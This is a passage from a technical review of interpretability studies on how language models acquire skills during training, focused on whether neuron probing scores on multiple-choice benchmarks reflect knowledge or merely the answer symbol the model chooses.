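$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

RankMe is $k$ when the variation is spread evenly over $k$ directions. In all the small models, it fell steeply during the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovered. For modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division), it fell to about 2 regardless of the model's size. On the hard tasks of addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, RankMe always fell before the capability appeared.

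The collapse that Billa calls a precursor happens so early that it would almost inevitably come before the models learned the hard tasks. It happens in the first thousand steps on every task, while at the middle level of difficulty, the models acquired the hard tasks after 2,600 to 6,900 steps. Billa found that among tasks of similar difficulty, RankMe didn't predict which one a model would learn first.

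The same is true of the Pythia models in Billa's study. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, activations on logical deduction problems collapsed at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Billa estimates that the recovery preceded the gain in accuracy by about 49,000 steps, or 103 billion tokens. But the 410-million-parameter model showed the same collapse and recovery, and its accuracy peaked at 28% before falling to 4%. The collapse is therefore weak evidence that a model will master the task, since it also occurs in a model that never does.

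### Features that form before the loss falls

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for hidden progress in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, because they looked for specific intermediate results of known algorithms. They trained separate models on ten tasks, in 18,544 runs with different amounts of computation. On six tasks, the best loss models reached stayed flat or fell slowly as computation increased, then dropped rapidly.

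Binary addition shows how a model can make progress that its loss doesn't reflect. Each digit of the sum depends on the two input digits in that column and the carry from the previous one:

$$z_i=x_i\oplus y_i\oplus c_i$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of the terms are 1, and 0 otherwise. If a model can compute the carry but can't yet combine it with the input digits, knowing the carry doesn't help it predict $z_i$, because with random inputs $x_i\oplus y_i$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The carry becomes useful only when the model can compute all the terms and combine them.

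Naidu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the residual stream at each layer and token position, using 10,000 examples unseen in training, and compared the results with those from models with random weights. The probes detected carries before the loss on addition fell. In breadth-first search, which explores a network of connected points, they detected the queue of points still to visit. These "quiet features", as Naidu and colleagues call them, appeared early both across models trained with different amounts of computation and within a single training run.

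The researchers then removed each feature by shifting the residual stream just far enough that the probe could no longer detect it. If the probe's output is $w\cdot x+b$, the shifted vector is

$$x^*=x-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Removing the carry lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on 16-bit addition and by 75 points on 64-bit addition. Removing the queue lowered accuracy by 44 points. Removing a random direction generally lowered accuracy less. Removing the first input digit had erratic effects, with no loss of accuracy at 16 bits, a 93-point loss at 32 bits and a 6-point loss at 64 bits.

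A model can lose 75 points only if it has already learned the task, so these experiments show that trained models depend on the features, but not that the features had any effect while the loss was still flat. Many quiet features also became harder to detect after the loss fell, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched to other representations.

### The order in which models acquire skills

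A language model can keep learning while its benchmark accuracy stalls. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combine others. For example, one task might be to turn "run" into "running", another to write a word in capitals, and a third to do both and write "RUNNING". They used about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model's training and counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

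Copying and working out whom a pronoun refers to came early, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks in the order each model learned them and compared the rankings for 45 pairs of models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Skills that combine two others came no earlier than either component in 54 of 76 cases, before one component in 19, and before both in three.

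Nakagi and colleagues also studied two of these models, OLMo-2 7B and Amber. The orders in which the two acquired skills had a correlation of 0.88, although only OLMo-2 went on to answer the benchmark questions well. Two models can therefore acquire simple skills in nearly the same order and still differ in whether they reach the third stage. The Pythia models in the comparison were trained on only 300 billion tokens, so they acquired all their skills before the point where the third stage begins in the other models. Between 10 and 300 billion tokens, the ability to answer multiple-choice questions stalls while simpler skills continue to appear.

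The correlation of 0.81 overstates how well models agree on timing. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks a model never learned into one group at the end of its ranking, so two models that fail the same hard tasks appear to agree even though those tasks have no dates to compare. Some tasks have only 10 or 20 questions, so a single answer can move the date by a checkpoint. The result also depends on the definition of emergence. When the researchers dated each skill to the point where a model reached 80% of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair of models it was 0.08. They argue that this second definition is misleading, because a weak model can reach 80% of a low maximum very early without being able to do the task. This objection is reasonable, but it also means that the stable order reflects how difficult the tasks are for models more than when their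 learning speeds up.

### Neurons that separate similar words

The studies compared so far measure when skills or information appear in whole layers. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, followed single neurons through the training of Pythia models. For every token in a sample of Wikipedia text, they recorded each neuron's pre-activation, which is the product of its input weights and the input vector before the nonlinear function is applied. Most neurons' values roughly follow a bell curve, but a few have a very different distribution, such as one with several peaks.

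Kong and colleagues measure the difference by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values would have to move to form a bell curve. They first rescale each neuron's values to the same mean and variance, so only the shape of the distribution counts. Neurons with a large distance tend to give very different values to similar inputs. One neuron in Pythia 1.4B separates the preposition "for" from the article "the", mostly by giving them negative values of different sizes.

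For each finished model, the researchers picked the 1% of neurons in the second feed-forward block with the largest distances and traced them back through the model's checkpoints. The distances grew rapidly in the first 25,000 steps (about 50 billion tokens), and by then the most extreme neurons already stood out. In the OLMo-2 series, 50 billion tokens is early in the stall in benchmark accuracy. The distances rose along with accuracy on a grammar test in which the model must give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. This test doesn't use option letters, so a model can pass it before it learns to answer multiple-choice questions.

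To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Kong and colleagues set their negative pre-activations to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing this to the 1% of neurons with the largest distances in each layer harmed grammar much more than doing it to the 40% with the smallest distances, although both changes made the model about equally bad at predicting text. On eight other benchmarks, including ARC and HellaSwag, changing the 40% did more harm, raising errors by about 11 points, compared with 4 for the 1%. The researchers repeated the intervention at successive checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B and found that it harmed grammar more as the neurons' distances grew.

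This is good evidence that individual neurons can take on a role early and that the model comes to rely on them. But the neurons were chosen at the end of training, so any that were extreme at 20 billion tokens but ordinary by the end were left out. The study therefore can't show how many neurons took on such a role and later lost it.

### Differences between training runs

Nakagi and colleagues examined one training run per model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the random starting weights. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. In one task, the model sees a series of digits, then the start of the same series again, and has to predict the next digit. They looked for the first checkpoint at which the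 correct digit was the most likely next token.

Models of the same size learned the task at very different points in training. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. With only one run per model, a difference or similarity in when two models learned the task may therefore be due to chance.

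These jumps are better evidence of abrupt learning than the third stage in OLMo-2. Pythia checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart, and the probability of the correct digit stayed very low until it rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because probability is a continuous measure, the jump isn't an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong. Such artefacts do occur. Billa found that the log-probability of the correct answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%.

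Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention. They ran the checkpoint from just before a jump, but replaced the attention patterns of selected heads (the separate units of an attention block) with those from just after the jump. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. Feed-forward neurons at the last token of a benchmark prompt get all their information about the question and its options through attention. A rise in their scores could therefore start with a change in an attention block, even if the neurons' own weights stay nearly the same.

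The results may not carry over to the benchmark scores. Baherwani and colleagues studied simple tasks in models under a billion parameters, and mostly timed the response to a single prompt. MMLU accuracy is an average over thousands of questions. If a model learned to answer each question at a different random moment, the average would rise smoothly, and the timing of its rise would vary less from run to run than the timing for any one question.

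### Why the scores do not run ahead of accuracy

Billa's classifiers and the probes of Naidu and colleagues can detect progress before behaviour improves, while the scores of Nakagi and colleagues rise at about the same time as accuracy. The most important difference is what each method is meant to detect. A carry is an intermediate result, and a model can learn to compute it long before it can write the sum. The correct option letter is the answer itself, so once neurons in a late layer track it, the model has little left to compute. If some neurons reflect the letter the model is about to write, rising accuracy alone will raise their scores.

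Billa's classifiers also predict the answer itself, but they combine all the numbers in a layer. This makes them far more sensitive to weak signals. Suppose $n$ neurons each have a correlation of $r$ with the label "A is correct", and their other variation is independent. The best linear combination then has a correlation of

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{nr^2}{1-r^2+nr^2}}$$

With 100 neurons and $r=0.05$, this gives $R\approx0.45$. A classifier using the whole layer would find a clear relation, but the average score per neuron would be only 0.05, which is easy to overlook. Real neurons are not independent, so the actual gain would be smaller.

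The checkpoints may also be too far apart to show a lead. Billa reports a lead of 103 billion tokens for logical deduction, but the gap between OLMo-2's checkpoint at 302 billion tokens and the next one is at least three times that long.

Fitting a linear classifier to whole layers of the existing OLMo-2 checkpoints would help to separate these explanations. Twelve closely spaced checkpoints fall between 10 and 302 billion tokens, where accuracy is stalled. If the classifier could predict the correct letter on new questions there, the information was present but spread too thinly across neurons to show up in single-neuron scores. If it could not, the model had probably not yet linked its knowledge to the option letters in a form that a linear classifier can detect.

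## Whether the scores reflect knowledge or the answer symbol

Nakagi and colleagues record each neuron's activation just before the model writes its answer. In the question about warrantless searches, the correct answer is "cold pursuit", the first option, so a model that gets the question right is about to write "A".

A neuron active at that moment might carry information about the content of the answer (the idea of cold pursuit), which option is correct (here the first), or which symbol the model is about to write, whether or not that symbol is right.

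Content alone is unlikely to produce a high score, because it is almost unrelated to the letter. The correct option and the chosen symbol are much harder to tell apart. In an ordinary prompt, the first option is always labeled A, and the model's answer matches the correct one unless the model makes a mistake. A neuron that only reflects the model's choice will therefore also correlate with the correct option, and more strongly as the model makes fewer mistakes.

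### How accuracy alone can raise a score

Nakagi and colleagues do not calculate how large this effect could be. The calculation below is based on the definition of the score and is not one of their findings.

Suppose a benchmark has $k$ options per question, each correct equally often, and a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly. Suppose also that the model is equally accurate whichever option is correct, that its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, and that a neuron carries information only about which option the model chooses. Then, among questions where the model chooses the same option, the neuron's activation is unrelated to which option is correct. Let $m_i$ be the neuron's mean activation when the model chooses option $i$, and $\bar m$ the average of these means.

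When option $i$ is correct, the model chooses it with probability $a$ and each other option with probability $(1-a)/(k-1)$. The neuron's mean activation on these questions is

$$a\,m_i+\frac{1-a}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}m_j=\bar m+\frac{ka-1}{k-1}\,(m_i-\bar m)$$

because the means for the other options add up to $k\bar m-m_i$. Sorting the questions by correct option instead of chosen option thus shrinks every deviation from the average by the same factor. The neuron's total variance doesn't depend on how we sort the questions, so the score shrinks by that factor too:

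$$r_{\text{correct}}=\frac{ka-1}{k-1}\;r_{\text{chosen}}$$

The factor is the share of questions a model would have to know to reach accuracy $a$ if it guessed evenly on the rest. For a test with four options, the table shows the factor's effect on a neuron whose score against the chosen symbol is always 0.50.

| Benchmark accuracy | Factor | Score against the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
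| 30% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 45% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

If accuracy doubles from 30% to 60%, the score rises sevenfold even though the neuron has not changed. On the MMLU test questions, a score of 0.03 is less than two standard deviations from zero, so the neuron would at first seem unrelated to the task and later seem to have specialized in it. With five options, as in CSQA, the same rise in accuracy multiplies the score by four.

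Real models break some of these assumptions. Suppose a model writes "A" whenever it doesn't know the answer. The gaps between the option means still shrink by the same factor, but the neuron's total variance now depends on how often the model writes each letter. The score still rises about sevenfold for a neuron that responds weakly to the choice of A, but only about threefold, from 0.13 to 0.42, for a neuron whose activation depends only on that choice. The score would rise faster than the formula predicts if the neuron responds more strongly when the model is confident and the model is more confident when it is right.

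The late rise in the average score could therefore mostly reflect rising accuracy. Amber fits this explanation least well, because its scores rose somewhat although its accuracy never got past the level of instruction following, and the factor is zero at chance accuracy. But even a small improvement in accuracy, from 25% to 30%, would lift a symbol neuron's score slightly above zero.

Nakagi and colleagues could check this without rerunning a model if they kept its individual answers. They would score each neuron again, using the model's own answer as the label. If that score stays level while the score against the correct option rises, the neurons have only tracked the model's choices.

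### How models choose an option and write its symbol

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) traced the last steps by which Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, answers multiple-choice questions. They took six MMLU subjects on which the model does well and measured how much each attention head and feed-forward block directly raised the correct letter above the other three. Thirty-two heads and 13 feed-forward blocks accounted for 80% of the positive effect. They then ran the model on one question but replaced these 45 components' outputs with their outputs on another question, a technique called activation patching. The model gave the other question's letter with most of its usual accuracy.

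Some attention heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers, attend from the last token of the prompt to the end of the correct option's text. "Correct letter" heads then use what these add to the residual stream to attend to that option's letter and copy it to the output. By this account, the model selects an option before it retrieves the letter.

Most of the 13 feed-forward blocks strongly raised one or two letters when those were correct, and did little for the others or even lowered them. We would expect this if these blocks contain neurons for particular symbols. But Lieberum and colleagues treated each block as a unit, and they recommend that later work examine the hidden neurons or groups of them.

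In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied a model much closer to the probing results, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-0724 7B. They gave it the same question twice, with the correct answer in a different position each time. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the last token's residual stream in one run with that from the other. Replacing it before layer 22 had no visible effect, while from layer 24 onwards the model switched to the other run's letter. A single attention head in layer 24 caused most of the switch. The attention blocks in layers 26, 27 and 29 then raised the chosen letter above the others. The pattern was similar on MMLU, HellaSwag and a simple copying task, although the model's accuracy on the three differed widely.

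These layers match layers 25 to 32, where Nakagi and colleagues find that OLMo-0724's probing scores rise. Wiegreffe and colleagues seem to count layers from zero, since they call layers 29 to 31 the last layers of a 32-layer model. If so, their layer 24 is Nakagi and colleagues' layer 25, where the scores begin to rise. Any neuron after that point reads a residual stream that already contains the model's choice.

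In the same experiments, the feed-forward blocks raised the output scores of all four letters about equally, so they had little direct effect on which letter the model chose. Their neurons could still have high probing scores, because those scores depend on what a neuron responds to, while Wiegreffe and colleagues measured what the blocks add directly to each letter's output score. A late neuron could respond strongly to the choice of "B" and have almost no effect on whether the model writes it.

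### The option first, then the symbol

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) also looked for the answer at earlier points in the prompt. They used two instruction-trained models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, and 2,365 easy science questions from ARC. At each layer, they trained linear classifiers on the whole residual stream to predict which of the four options the model would choose. One set of classifiers was trained at the line break after the last option, and another at the tokens of the closing "Answer: (".

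They then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in the same order, so that the first option might now be "C". Without retraining, the classifiers in the middle layers at the line break still identified the winning option's place in the list, but not its new letter. In late layers near the end of the prompt, the classifiers identified the new letter almost perfectly but failed to identify the option's place.

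Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first pick an option and later attach it to a symbol. Nakagi and colleagues measured late layers at the last token, where the model would already have attached the symbol. The comparison is indirect, because Wong and colleagues tested whole residual streams in different models and only at the end of training. They also describe their label sometimes as the correct option and sometimes as the model's own answer. Their shuffling separates an option's position from its letter, but it can't distinguish the correct letter from the one the model chose.

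The models also evaluate each option as they process it. At the line break after an option, a classifier could often predict whether the model would select that option. The classifier uses a single direction in the residual stream. Swapping the values along this direction between the correct option and a wrong one moved the output scores 75% to 87% of the way to the answer for the newly marked option in Llama, and 38% to 45% of the way in Qwen. So useful information about the answer exists well before the last token, at positions that the probing scores don't cover.

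Matching an option to its symbol is an example of binding, the linking of two items that happen to appear together in a text. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reviews three ways a model can retrieve such a link, using prompts about objects in boxes. A positional mechanism retrieves the third box because the object in the query belongs to the third pair. A lexical mechanism uses the identity of that object, and a reflexive mechanism uses the target box itself. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports signals of all three at the last token. If models handle multiple-choice prompts similarly, some neurons may carry an option's place in the list while others carry its symbol, and a single average score would combine them.

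### When a model learns to match symbols to options

To follow the format, a model has to reply with one of the permitted symbols and match that symbol to the option it selects. Lieberum and colleagues separated these two skills with questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options is equal to a given word fragment. Chinchilla models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters gave nearly all the probability to the four letters but spread it evenly among them. Only the 70-billion-parameter model could pick the right letter.

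On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 26% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters and 32% when they compared those of the answer texts. The largest model scored 68% and 65%, respectively. The smaller model therefore seems to have had some knowledge that it couldn't use to choose the correct letter.

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured when the base version of OLMo-0724 7B, which Nakagi and colleagues also examined, learned the second skill. Their copying task used prompts such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours labelled with letters. They compared only the probabilities of the four symbols, so a checkpoint couldn't fail by writing something else. Accuracy was near chance after 80,000 training steps and close to 100% after 100,000.

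OLMo-0724 trains on about 4.2 billion tokens per thousand steps, so this jump falls between about 335 and 419 billion tokens. Nakagi and colleagues have no checkpoint in that interval. Their nearest checkpoints on either side are at 72,000 and 149,500 steps, or about 302 and 627 billion tokens, and the late rise in accuracy and probing scores begins between them.

If OLMo-0724 learned to match letters to options only after 335 billion tokens, part of its late gain in accuracy comes from learning the format rather than from getting better at the tasks. It may have encoded many of the answers earlier. Learning the format can't explain the whole gain, since the model had nearly mastered the copying task by 419 billion tokens and some checkpoints that did well on it still did poorly on harder benchmarks. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not run this test on OLMo-2 or LLM-jp.

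After the model had learned the format, it still ranked the correct letter first by only a small margin at 100,000 and 200,000 steps. That margin grew considerably with further training. A neuron's relation to the chosen symbol may strengthen in the same way. Its probing score would then rise both because the model chooses correctly more often and because the neuron distinguishes the choices more clearly.

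Studies of small models on artificial tasks may help explain why binding appears when it does. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on sequences in which each name has a new attribute every time, and found that a larger vocabulary made a general binding mechanism more likely. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), a model first learned shortcuts tied to particular lines of a program. It later developed a general mechanism that built on these shortcuts and overrode them when they gave the wrong answer. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, which would delay the skill even though it is not inherently hard to learn.

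### Tests that would separate the readings

The three kinds of neuron would behave differently if researchers changed the prompts or restricted the questions.

| Test | Neuron carries the answer's content | Neuron carries the correct option's place | Neuron carries the model's chosen symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options, keep A to D in sequence | Activation stays about the same | Activation follows the correct option | Activation follows the model's answer |
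| Keep the order of the options, reassign the letters | Activation stays about the same | Activation stays about the same | Activation follows the letter the model writes |
| Fit on correctly answered questions, test on wrongly answered ones | Score near zero | Score stays positive | Score turns negative |

Nakagi and colleagues report none of these tests for their neuron scores, but researchers who study the answering mechanism have run several of them on whole layers and attention heads.

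Reordering the options is the simplest test. Wiegreffe and colleagues presented every question in four versions, with the correct answer in each position once, to measure accuracy and to create the pairs for their replacement experiments. Comparing each single neuron with itself across the four versions of a question would remove most of the variation due to topic and make weak effects easier to see. But a neuron that carries the option's position and one that carries the symbol would still look alike whenever the model answers correctly.

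Changing the answer symbols tests whether a neuron's score depends on the symbol itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced A to D with Q, Z, R and X. In earlier layers, the instruction-trained OLMo gave some probability to A, B, C or D, although none of these letters appeared in the prompt. It switched to the new symbols only at layer 29. When they patched between prompts with letters and prompts with digits, keeping the correct answer in the same position, the effect again appeared at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the symbol at that position. If this is right, neurons between those layers should keep their scores when the symbols change, and later neurons should lose them.

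Lieberum and colleagues found that Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads rely partly on an option's place in the list and partly on the specific letters A, B, C and D. When the labels were random capitals, transferring these heads' attention between prompts still recovered a third to a half of the loss. When the labels were the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads hardly seemed to contribute, so results for letters may not hold for CSQA, which uses digits.

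Wrongly answered questions help distinguish neurons that track the correct option from neurons that track the chosen symbol. On these questions the correct option is never the one the model chose, so the two are negatively related. Setting $a=0$ in the formula gives a factor of −1/3 for four options. If researchers fitted a new regression to the wrong answers alone, it would fit this reversed pattern, and a symbol neuron that scores 0.45 against the chosen symbol would score 0.15 against the correct option. Researchers should instead fit the weights on correctly answered questions and keep them fixed. The symbol neuron would then score −0.15, while a neuron that tracks the correct option would keep a positive score.

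A model with 60% accuracy gets about 1,090 of the 2,715 MMLU test questions wrong, which is enough to detect a correlation of this size. Researchers could also look only at the questions the model answered "C" and check whether the neuron's activation still depends on the correct option. If it does, the neuron carries information beyond the model's final choice. That information might be knowledge the model failed to use, or only a trace of the option it ranked second.

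To test whether a neuron's activation reflects the content of the answer, researchers would have to change the label. They could represent each correct answer's text as a list of numbers, fit a regression that predicts the neuron's activation from it, and test the regression on held-out answers. Because the prompt contains the text of every option, they would also have to repeat the procedure with wrong options and compare the results. Separately, they could compare the probabilities of the answer texts at every checkpoint, as Lieberum and colleagues did for finished models, to find when the model gives the right answer's text the highest probability without needing its letter.

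### Why information about the option is still relevant

A neuron that carries only the symbol the model chose can still be informative about the task. Its score against the correct option is zero while the model guesses, and rises only when the model's choices depend on which answer is right. To choose well, the model has to process the question, compare the options and pass the result to the last token. A high score in a late layer is therefore good evidence that the model has carried out these steps somewhere, even if the neuron played no part in them.

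The experiments with Llama and Qwen suggest that models pick an option before they pick its symbol, so a neuron that tracks the correct option's position would take part in an intermediate step of answering. It would also be more general than a neuron for the letter "B", because it would work with any set of symbols.

A model can pick the right option without knowing the subject. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that language models reach high accuracy on some benchmarks when they see only the options, without the question. The study found no strong evidence that the models had memorised the tests, and it considered other explanations, such as the models comparing the options with one another. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, the even one stands out. A neuron could track the correct option by responding to such patterns. Rerunning the prompts without the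 question text would identify these neurons, because their scores would stay high.

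## What correlated scores across tasks show

Nakagi and colleagues gave each neuron a separate probing score for every benchmark, so they could check whether neurons that score high on one benchmark also score high on another. For pairs of English benchmarks, they computed Pearson's correlation between the scores across neurons in layer 25 of OLMo-2. The correlation was 0.864 between MMLU and ARC, but CSQA's correlation was only 0.029 with MMLU and 0.027 with ARC. They describe HellaSwag's correlations with MMLU and ARC as moderately positive, and report no correlation between CSQA and any other benchmark. Layer 30 of OLMo-0724 gave similar results.

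Neurons' MMLU scores account for about 75% of the variance in their ARC scores (0.864 squared) but less than 0.1% of the variance in their CSQA scores.

Three assumptions, all open to doubt, are needed to conclude from the correlations that MMLU and ARC draw on a shared ability, such as recalling scientific facts, and that CSQA draws on a different one. The first is that a neuron's score measures its part in the ability. The second is that a high correlation means the same neurons are involved in both tasks, and the third is that those neurons do the same thing in each.

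### What the correlation compares

A probing score expresses how strongly a neuron's activation depends on the correct option. It doesn't show which option the neuron responds to, or whether its activation rises or falls. Take two invented neurons whose activations have a standard deviation of 1 among questions with the same answer:

| | Mean on MMLU (A correct / other) | Mean on ARC (A correct / other) | Score on MMLU | Score on ARC |
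|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.2 / 0.4 | 1.2 / 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.2 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both neurons are at the same point on the plot. But neuron 2 is more active when A is correct on MMLU and less active when A is correct on ARC, so a later layer that used its activity to identify "A" on one test would make mistakes on the other. A layer made up entirely of such neurons could still have a cross-task correlation close to 1.

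Researchers could tell the two neurons apart by fitting the regression on MMLU and using the same weights to predict activations on ARC. Neuron 1 would score 0.33 and neuron 2 −0.33. Nakagi and colleagues fitted weights for both benchmarks but do not report this comparison. The codes probably agree, since it is hard to see why many neurons would reverse between two tests with the same answer letters. However, the correlation of 0.864 is not evidence that the codes agree.

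A high correlation can also come from a small group of neurons. If 100 of 4,096 neurons score 0.4 on both tasks, and the other neurons' scores are noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the correlation is about 0.90, although the two scores are unrelated in nearly 98% of the neurons. The rank correlation, which gives extreme scores less weight, would be only about 0.07. Without the rank correlation, a correlation of 0.864 could come from a whole layer or from a few very responsive neurons.

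Two tasks can have neurons in common even when the correlation between their scores is near zero. Nakagi and colleagues report that some neurons became specialised for all the tasks and others for only some of them. If a fifth of 4,096 neurons scored high on MMLU and, independently, a fifth scored high on CSQA, about 160 would score high on both by chance, so only a larger overlap would be evidence of sharing.

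The plots also show neurons at three checkpoints in different colours but give only one coefficient per pair of tasks, and Nakagi and colleagues don't explain in the caption or the text whether it covers one checkpoint or all three. If they pooled the checkpoints, rising scores alone would have raised the correlations. For example, if average scores on two tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.07 to 0.12, and individual scores at each checkpoint were unrelated and had a standard deviation of 0.05, the pooled correlation would be 0.40.

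Pooling could therefore have inflated the correlation between MMLU and ARC. It can't easily explain the correlations for CSQA, because CSQA scores also rose during training, so pooling would have pushed those correlations up. Computing separate coefficients for each checkpoint would remove the doubt and show whether the link between MMLU and ARC existed before the late rise in scores or grew with it.

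### From shared neurons to a shared ability

A neuron can have a high score merely because it tracks the symbol the model is about to write. The model's accuracy on a benchmark scales all these neurons' scores by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the correlation between two benchmarks' scores across them. If each neuron responded to the choice of "A" as strongly on MMLU as on ARC, the two sets of scores would correlate almost perfectly apart from noise, even if the model used entirely different knowledge to answer the two tests.

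Wong and colleagues trained a classifier on ARC's science questions to predict, at the end of each option, whether the model would choose it. They then applied it without retraining to questions that need no science, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" In the middle and late layers of both their models, the classifier ranked the chosen option first every time. It had evidently learned to detect something general about how a model represents the option it will choose. This experiment concerns directions in the residual stream at earlier tokens, so it doesn't directly explain the neuron scores, but it does show that two tasks can share an internal signal without requiring the same knowledge.

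The remaining premise is that a shared neuron does the same thing in both tasks. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, give an example of evidence for this. They gave three Llama 3 models the same sums as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. For each format, they replaced the activation of each neuron in the later layers at the last token with its activation on another problem, then ranked the neurons by how this changed the probabilities of the two answers. A small set of neurons ranked high in all three formats.

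The researchers then looked for arithmetic problems that a model solved in one format and got wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They also classified the neurons by the inputs that activated them most, such as numbers within a certain range or results with a certain remainder, and the neurons generally kept the same classification across formats.

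The copying experiment has another possible explanation, however. The correct answer is the same number in all three formats. If the copied activations already encode that number, they would correct the error even if the model computes the answer differently in each format. As a control, Naganna and colleagues also copied activations from sums with different numbers, but those sums would usually have different answers. Sums with different numbers and the same answer, such as 3 + 5 and 2 + 6, would be a better control. Their classification of neurons is harder to explain by the output alone, because some of the patterns concern the numbers in the question.

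Nakagi and colleagues report neither an intervention nor a classification of this kind. Their correlation is equally compatible with a shared computation and with neurons that take part only in writing the answer.

### Letters and digits

The answer formats in the prompts may explain the correlations more simply. MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag require letters as answers, while CSQA requires digits. A neuron that is active when the model is about to write "A" can score high on all three benchmarks with letter answers, but there is no reason to expect it to score high on CSQA. A neuron for "0" would show the opposite pattern. If most high scores come from neurons like these, CSQA scores would be unrelated to scores on the other benchmarks, whatever abilities the benchmarks require.

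This explanation requires the model to already treat letters and digits differently by the layer in question, and there is good evidence that OLMo-0724 does. In the instruction-tuned version, Wiegreffe and colleagues could switch the answer between letters and digits at one layer, which is probably layer 30 in the numbering of Nakagi and colleagues, the layer that gave the cross-task correlations for this model. When the options had the digits 1 to 4, the model also gave the letters A to D almost no probability at any layer, so it doesn't seem to choose a letter first and translate it into a digit.

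There is no comparable experiment for layer 25 of OLMo-2, but most high-scoring neurons there are unlikely to track the correct option's place in the list. If they did, a neuron for the first option would score high whether its label was "A" or "0". CSQA scores should then correlate with MMLU scores, but the correlation is near zero.

Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-0724 represents the answer's position several layers before its symbol. If the base version does the same, the correlation between MMLU and CSQA should be higher in layer 25 than in layer 30, which can be tested without new prompts. If the correlation is near zero in both layers, either the neurons never track position alone or the difference between the benchmarks has another cause.

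CSQA also differs from the other benchmarks in ways unrelated to letters and digits. It has five options instead of four, and most are only a word or two long, whereas HellaSwag's are phrases or whole passages. The solved examples in its prompt are sometimes odd, such as a question about what you call an airport for public use that lists "airport" among the options. The model may therefore process these questions differently, and any of these differences could lower the correlation.

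Nakagi and colleagues suggest that neurons' scores, and therefore the correlations between them, reflect characteristics of the tasks such as "required capabilities, difficulty levels, and answer formats". Their data can't show how much each of these contributes, because the only benchmark with digits also differs from the others in difficulty and required capabilities.

### The overlap between ARC and MMLU

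MMLU and ARC both include school science, in addition to sharing answer letters. A common topic can't produce high scores by itself, but it could matter if neurons combine topic and letter. Because a gated neuron multiplies two dot products, it could respond to the choice of "B" mainly on science questions. It would then have a high score on ARC, a lower one on MMLU, where only some questions are about science, and one near zero on HellaSwag.

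Researchers could test whether a shared topic explains the correlation between ARC and MMLU scores by scoring the neurons separately on MMLU's science subjects and on subjects such as law and history. If it does, ARC scores should correlate more strongly with the science scores. The two groups of subjects would need equal numbers of questions and similar accuracy, because noisier scores lower a correlation even when the underlying relation is the same.

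### Whether noise hides a link with CommonsenseQA

Noise also offers a possible explanation for CSQA's correlations. If a neuron's true scores on two tasks are related but the measurements are noisy, the measured correlation is lower than the true one:

$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, meaning the share of each set's variance that comes from real differences between neurons. If all neurons had the same true score on one task, the reliability of that task's scores would be 0, and they would not correlate with anything.

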